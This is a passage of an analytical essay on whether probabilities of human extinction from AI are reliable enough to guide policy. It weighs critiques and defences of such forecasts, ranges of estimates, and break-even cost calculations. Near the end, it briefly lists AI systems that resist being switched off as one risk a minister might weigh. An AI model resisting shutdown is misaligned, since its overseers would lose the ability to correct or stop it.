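The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known criticism of these forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask for it in the debate about AI because most percentages come from some grounded method and so sound more reliable than words. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

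A forecaster could count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and using a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events, but Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro, though unprecedented, could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

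She could also reason from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't address whether people could control AGI.

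Finally, she could point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecast about aliens, and that records hardly reveal mistakes about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the forecaster without this floor score better.

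Those figures are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between their questions hide a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is far more than any tournament has asked about rare disasters, so the objection still holds.

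Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts, and they call the probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to help its computers run.

titotal reaches a similar verdict. He compares extinction forecasts with a guess at the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up still knows that the largest countries have a billion or so people and that Tanzania is not a microstate, so her guess has to fall within about five orders of magnitude. A probability of extinction has no such limits, and a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of a million may never notice. titotal accepts that people sometimes have to make up a number in order to decide anything. But he thinks estimates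 of extinction risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to enlighten them.

The critics can believe that AI will transform the world and still doubt that anybody can tell a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 10% one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do, and they want society's resilience to become central to defences against its risks. None of the four theses that sum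 up their outlook includes a probability.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some people make a more basic objection, that a probability only makes sense for something repeatable, like drawing balls from an urn. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers it in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines a team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and find it much harder than expected. Nobody would object if the team's leader called a landing "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, and a space agency would want to know how unlikely she meant. Giving a number, such as 5%, is simpler than inventing and explaining several more phrases.

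Other people complain that anyone who gives a number is claiming to know more about AI than anyone does. Alexander replies that a probability doesn't measure knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, should also say 50%. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a number can ask the forecaster.

His best argument is that these numbers are useful in practice. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better in the long run than one who used random numbers, because about 17% of the one-off events to which the team gives a 17% chance do happen.

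Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that such probabilities are legitimate in principle. Samotsvety's 17% is worth using, they argue, because similar forecasts have proved well calibrated, but forecasts of extinction from AI have no such record. Alexander concedes that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a tentative opinion. He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

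Scott Alexander is less convincing about complete ignorance. He writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that this sounds absurd only because people do know relevant things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls the 50% insane. One problem is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Destruction gets 50% if the only alternative is survival, but a third if survival is split into a world run by people and a world run by machines. This shows that ignorance alone can't produce a number, though that matters little for AI, since nobody is completely ignorant about it.

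Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She imagines one person who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack that used AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. Their numbers show that the attack would surprise only the first.

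The example also shows that numbers can be checked for consistency, an advantage Hickman doesn't mention. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If she sees a 1% chance of an attack that would raise her estimate to one in 1,000, her estimate today must be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she said. If she had said that extinction was "practically impossible", that an attack was "unlikely", and that it would make her "more concerned", nobody could have caught the mistake.

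Karger makes a more modest case. He told Luisa Rodriguez that the XPT's experts and superforecasters might both be wrong, but that their probabilities give other people a starting point for discussion. Readers can say that they are much less worried than the forecasters, or that the forecasters missed something important. He compares the project with the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation since the 1960s. Nobody can check extinction forecasts against outcomes, as economists soon can with inflation forecasts, but a survey can still record changes of opinion.

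The 2023 study supports Karger. Its sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, so they could focus their debate on what would happen afterwards. If they had only called powerful AI "likely", they might have taken longer to discover that they agreed.

### Are the estimates close to the truth?

Toby Ord warns that his estimates are meant to show only the right order of magnitude, according to a quotation in Aird's (2020) database of published estimates. We can partly test that claim by comparing his figures with those Pamlin and Armstrong published in 2015. Both lists cover about a century and concern outcomes from which humanity never recovers. The table uses the figures in Aird's database.

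| Cause | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong | Higher figure divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, or synthetic biology | 3% | 0.0001% | 30,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.00003% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 20 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 1.3 |

Whatever the true risk from engineered pathogens is, at least one of the two estimates is wrong by a factor of 170 or more, unless "engineered pandemics" and "synthetic biology" differ much more than they seem to. The lists agree closely only on asteroids, which astronomers can count. On AI, Ord gave about 10%, and Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0 to 10%, a range that almost any opinion would fit. In the XPT, Grilo's range for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, so people at one end or the other must be wrong by a factor of at least 600.

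Estimates that nobody can check can also be miscopied. Aird lists James Fodor's estimate of the existential risk from AI as 0.05%. Hadshar's later list has 0.0005%, perhaps because someone mistook the probability 0.0005 for a percentage. If Aird's figure is right, Ord's estimate is 200 times Fodor's, not 20,000 times. If a weather forecaster wrote 0.3% instead of 30%, people would soon notice the error when it rained, but both versions of Fodor's estimate look plausible.

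Random errors also tend to inflate the highest estimates. If a researcher ranks many threats by her estimates of their danger, the ones she happens to overestimate will move up the list, so her estimate for the top threat is probably too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who assesses 100 threats and is typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The threat at the top of her list usually seemed to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, when the true figure was around one in a million. The median overestimate was 60,000-fold.

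The size of that result depends heavily on titotal's assumptions. If the researcher were typically wrong by a factor of 10, the overestimate would be only about a hundredfold, according to a rough calculation with the same model. The model also assumes that 90% of threats have a true risk below one in a million. Someone who thinks machines more capable than people are unusually dangerous would reject that assumption for AI, so the model can't settle that disagreement. titotal acknowledges that he borrowed this pattern of risks from the sizes of disasters within one category, such as earthquakes, and that the true effect could be orders of magnitude larger or smaller.

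The effect is real, however, and it is stronger when there is less evidence. In a list like Ord's, it has probably inflated the figures for AI and engineered pandemics more than the figure for asteroids.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the superforecasters' estimates deserve the most trust, if any do, because past research found that domain experts forecast less well. But in the XPT the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates for 2100. So there is no good evidence that any group's figure for AI is within a factor of ten of the truth. Estimates for natural hazards have much better support because they rest on geological and astronomical records and on humanity's long survival.

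### Do they report what people believe?

An inaccurate estimate can still be a good guide to its author's opinion. Fodor told his readers not to take his estimates very seriously, and said he gave them largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord, which they do well even if both men are wrong.

Other people doubt that they have a stable number to report. Aird quotes Paul Christiano, who said in 2019 that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Christiano added that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. If he said 5% one day and 20% the next, his answers would still distinguish him from someone who believed 0.05%. But the public's answers in the XPT survey fell 750,000-fold when the form changed, so they are too unstable to distinguish one person's beliefs from another's. Researchers could find out which case is more typical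 of experts by asking them the same questions a few weeks apart in different formats.

Changes in one person's estimate may be easier to interpret than its level. Robins put the probability at 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), up from 3.38% about a year earlier. It is hard to see how believing 17.42% would differ from believing 17%, but a fivefold rise is much more informative than "I have become more worried". Alexander cites research in which the extra digits in superforecasters' probabilities made their forecasts more accurate. That research concerned ordinary events, and nobody has shown the same for extinction.

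Readers can also misunderstand a number that its author meant sincerely. Lina Khan seems to have meant her 15% to sound optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. She quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be only about 3% by the start of 2030, so her version overstates his estimate about threefold.

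Readers may also remember a forecaster's number but forget the doubt that came with it, and so think the forecaster is more certain than he is. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### Reporting a range

Hinton's two remarks are consistent if his opinion is a range rather than a single number. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities, and de Finetti's tickets can illustrate them. A ticket might pay $1,000 if some disaster happens that leaves people alive to collect. Someone with a credence of 2% should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at $20. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 10% would buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $100, but would do neither at prices in between.

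Narayanan and Kapoor think most forecasters are in the second position. They write that proper scoring rules assume each forecaster has one true belief, but forecasters tend to have a wide range. A forecaster who must give one number gets her best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, which may not be what people would call her opinion. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 3.4%, but the middle value is 0.1%. Readers of *Dissolving AI risk*, an essay on uncertainty in AI forecasts, argued about whether to use an ordinary average or a geometric one, which here would fall between those two figures. A forecaster who reports the whole range doesn't have to choose one of these numbers.

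But the ends of the range need as much justification as a single number would. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates, and Hickman asks which range they have in mind. A range as wide as Grilo's, from about one in a million to 37%, would include the typical views of both sides.

Evidence may not narrow a range either, because it multiplies the odds at both ends by the same factor, just as shared evidence does for two people with different priors. Someone might start with a range of one in a million to 10%, then learn something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Her new range would be about one in 100,000 to 53%. She has learned something important about AI, but the ratio between the odds at the two ends is the same as before.

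It is also hard to reward forecasters for giving good ranges. A forecaster who says "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, and the scores that tournaments use apply to single numbers. A range is often little help in deciding whether to adopt a policy, because the policy may be justified at one end of the range but not at the other.

### When a number changes a decision

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would cut a tenth off the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of lives saved is 8 billion times the risk, divided by ten. The last column of the table shows the most the measure could cost if the government will pay up to $1 million per life saved.

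| Risk before the measure | Expected lives saved | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 8 | $8 million |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters' median) | 3 million | $3 trillion |
| 3% (XPT AI experts' median) | 24 million | $24 trillion |

If the measure costs $100 billion, both medians support it. It would cost about $33,000 for each expected life at the superforecasters' figure and $4,200 at the experts'. At a risk of one in 100 million, it would cost $12.5 billion for each life, and the government should spend the money on almost anything else. In general, a measure that costs $C$ and cuts the risk by a fraction $r$, in a population of $N$ people whose lives the government values at $v$ each, is worth its cost if the risk is above

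$$p^{*}=\frac{C}{r\,N\,v}$$

For the $100 billion measure, $p^{*}$ is 0.0125%. The government therefore only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.0125%, and even a very rough estimate could help with that. The two medians, 0.38% and 3%, lead to different decisions only for measures that cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion.

The full range of answers is less helpful. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the XPT's superforecasters gave estimates so low that they look like zero on a graph of the results. Anyone who thinks those forecasters might be right can't be sure that even the $100 billion measure is worthwhile.

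Some analysts would look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever estimate is right. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends this approach, known as robust decision making, and suggests that a politician may want to pass a bill that halves some danger, whatever its original size. That works for cheap bills, but for expensive ones analysts need a rule for weighing the possible mistakes. One common rule is to make the worst mistake as small as possible. If the risk is somewhere between one in 100 million and 3%, this rule favours adopting the $100 billion measure, because adopting it could waste $100 billion at most, while rejecting it could lose lives worth nearly $24 trillion.

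If the measure cost $10 trillion, the rule would still favour it, because the worst loss from rejecting it would be $14 trillion. But if the top of the range were 2% instead of 3%, that loss would be $6 trillion, and the rule would favour rejecting it. At that cost, the decision depends on the top of the range, where worried and sceptical forecasters disagree most in percentage points.

Vaden Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would choose without this arithmetic. He recommends proposing several courses of action, inviting criticism of each, and taking the one that survives best. For example, protecting AI laboratories from theft might survive criticism both from people who put the risk at 0.1% and from people who put it at 20%. But Masrani also says the effort should be roughly proportional to the importance of the decision, and the importance of preventing extinction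 from AI depends partly on how likely it is.

People who are unsure of the risk use the expected-lives argument too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) doesn't know how worried to be, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, which assumes the risk is at least 0.1%. If it is 0.38%, the mathematicians would have to remove more than a quarter of it. If it is one in 100 million, removing all of it would save 80 lives in expectation.

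Counting future generations makes the estimate matter even less. Some writers argue that extinction would rule out so many future lives that even a small chance of preventing it outweighs almost anything else. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". One figure he quotes for the possible future population is 10<sup>52</sup> people. A measure that cut a one-in-100-million risk by a tenth would then save 10<sup>43</sup> lives in expectation, which would justify any amount of spending, and so would the same cut to a 3% risk. For anyone who accepts this reasoning, a better estimate would matter only if it could show that the risk was almost unimaginably small. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs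 anything they might give up on earth.

All these calculations also assume that someone knows how much a policy would change the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to illustrate the problem. If astronomers were certain to spot and deflect every dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction from one would be practically zero, but astronomers would still have to look for asteroids, because the probability would be that low only if they did. A 0.38% estimate for AI may likewise include the forecaster's expectation that governments and companies will take precautions, and her estimate without them might be much higher. The reader doubts that anyone can estimate what the risk from AI would be without precautions, since making a system do what its users want is both a precaution and part of making a good product.

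A policy could also raise the risk. Suppose the measure has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 45% chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected cut is then only 1%, and the expected number of lives saved falls to a tenth of the earlier figure, or about 300,000 at the superforecasters' median. Even good estimates of the overall risk don't help anyone decide whether the measure's chance of reducing it is 55% or 95%.

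Harford adds that people can get an accurate number for the wrong question. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought much about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A minister who somehow knew that AI had a 3% chance of causing extinction would still have to find out whether to worry more about engineered viruses, stolen models or systems that resist being switched off.

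### Who has to justify a costly policy?

Some sceptics in the 2023 study thought their own low estimates justified action. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who called a 1% risk high, and another who thought the overall risk looked low at a glance but was far too high given the stakes. If sceptics who disagree with the concerned group about almost everything else still want precautions, the exact probability may seem unimportant.

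Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the more a policy burdens people, the stronger its justification must be. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify has to explain to the people who would benefit from those models why they should give them up. "Experienced forecasters said 1%" is a poor explanation if the forecasters can't show how they arrived at 1%. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the biases that could make estimates too high, and leave it to those who want restrictions to defend their numbers.

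The sceptics' remarks conflict with this less than they seem to. A person can think a 1% risk of extinction is far too high to accept and still oppose a particular restriction because it would cost too much or wouldn't work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if the risk is high too. Hickman asks how much Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would increase the risk.

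The principle about freedom can work against the companies too. A company that builds a very powerful AI system is acting on the belief that the danger is acceptable. Reasonable people reject that belief, and they would die along with everyone else if it were wrong. Governments have a special duty to justify themselves, because they can force people to obey, but that doesn't make unrestricted development a neutral choice.

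The break-even formula shows roughly how good the grounds need to be. A measure that costs $100 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.0125%. Both XPT medians are at least 30 times that, which leaves some room for error, though perhaps not enough to allow for the optimizer's curse that titotal describes. A restriction on AI that cost the world $10 trillion in lost growth, and also cut the risk by a tenth, would need a risk above 1.25%. The superforecasters' median is below that and the AI experts' is above it, and nobody has yet found a way to show which group is right.
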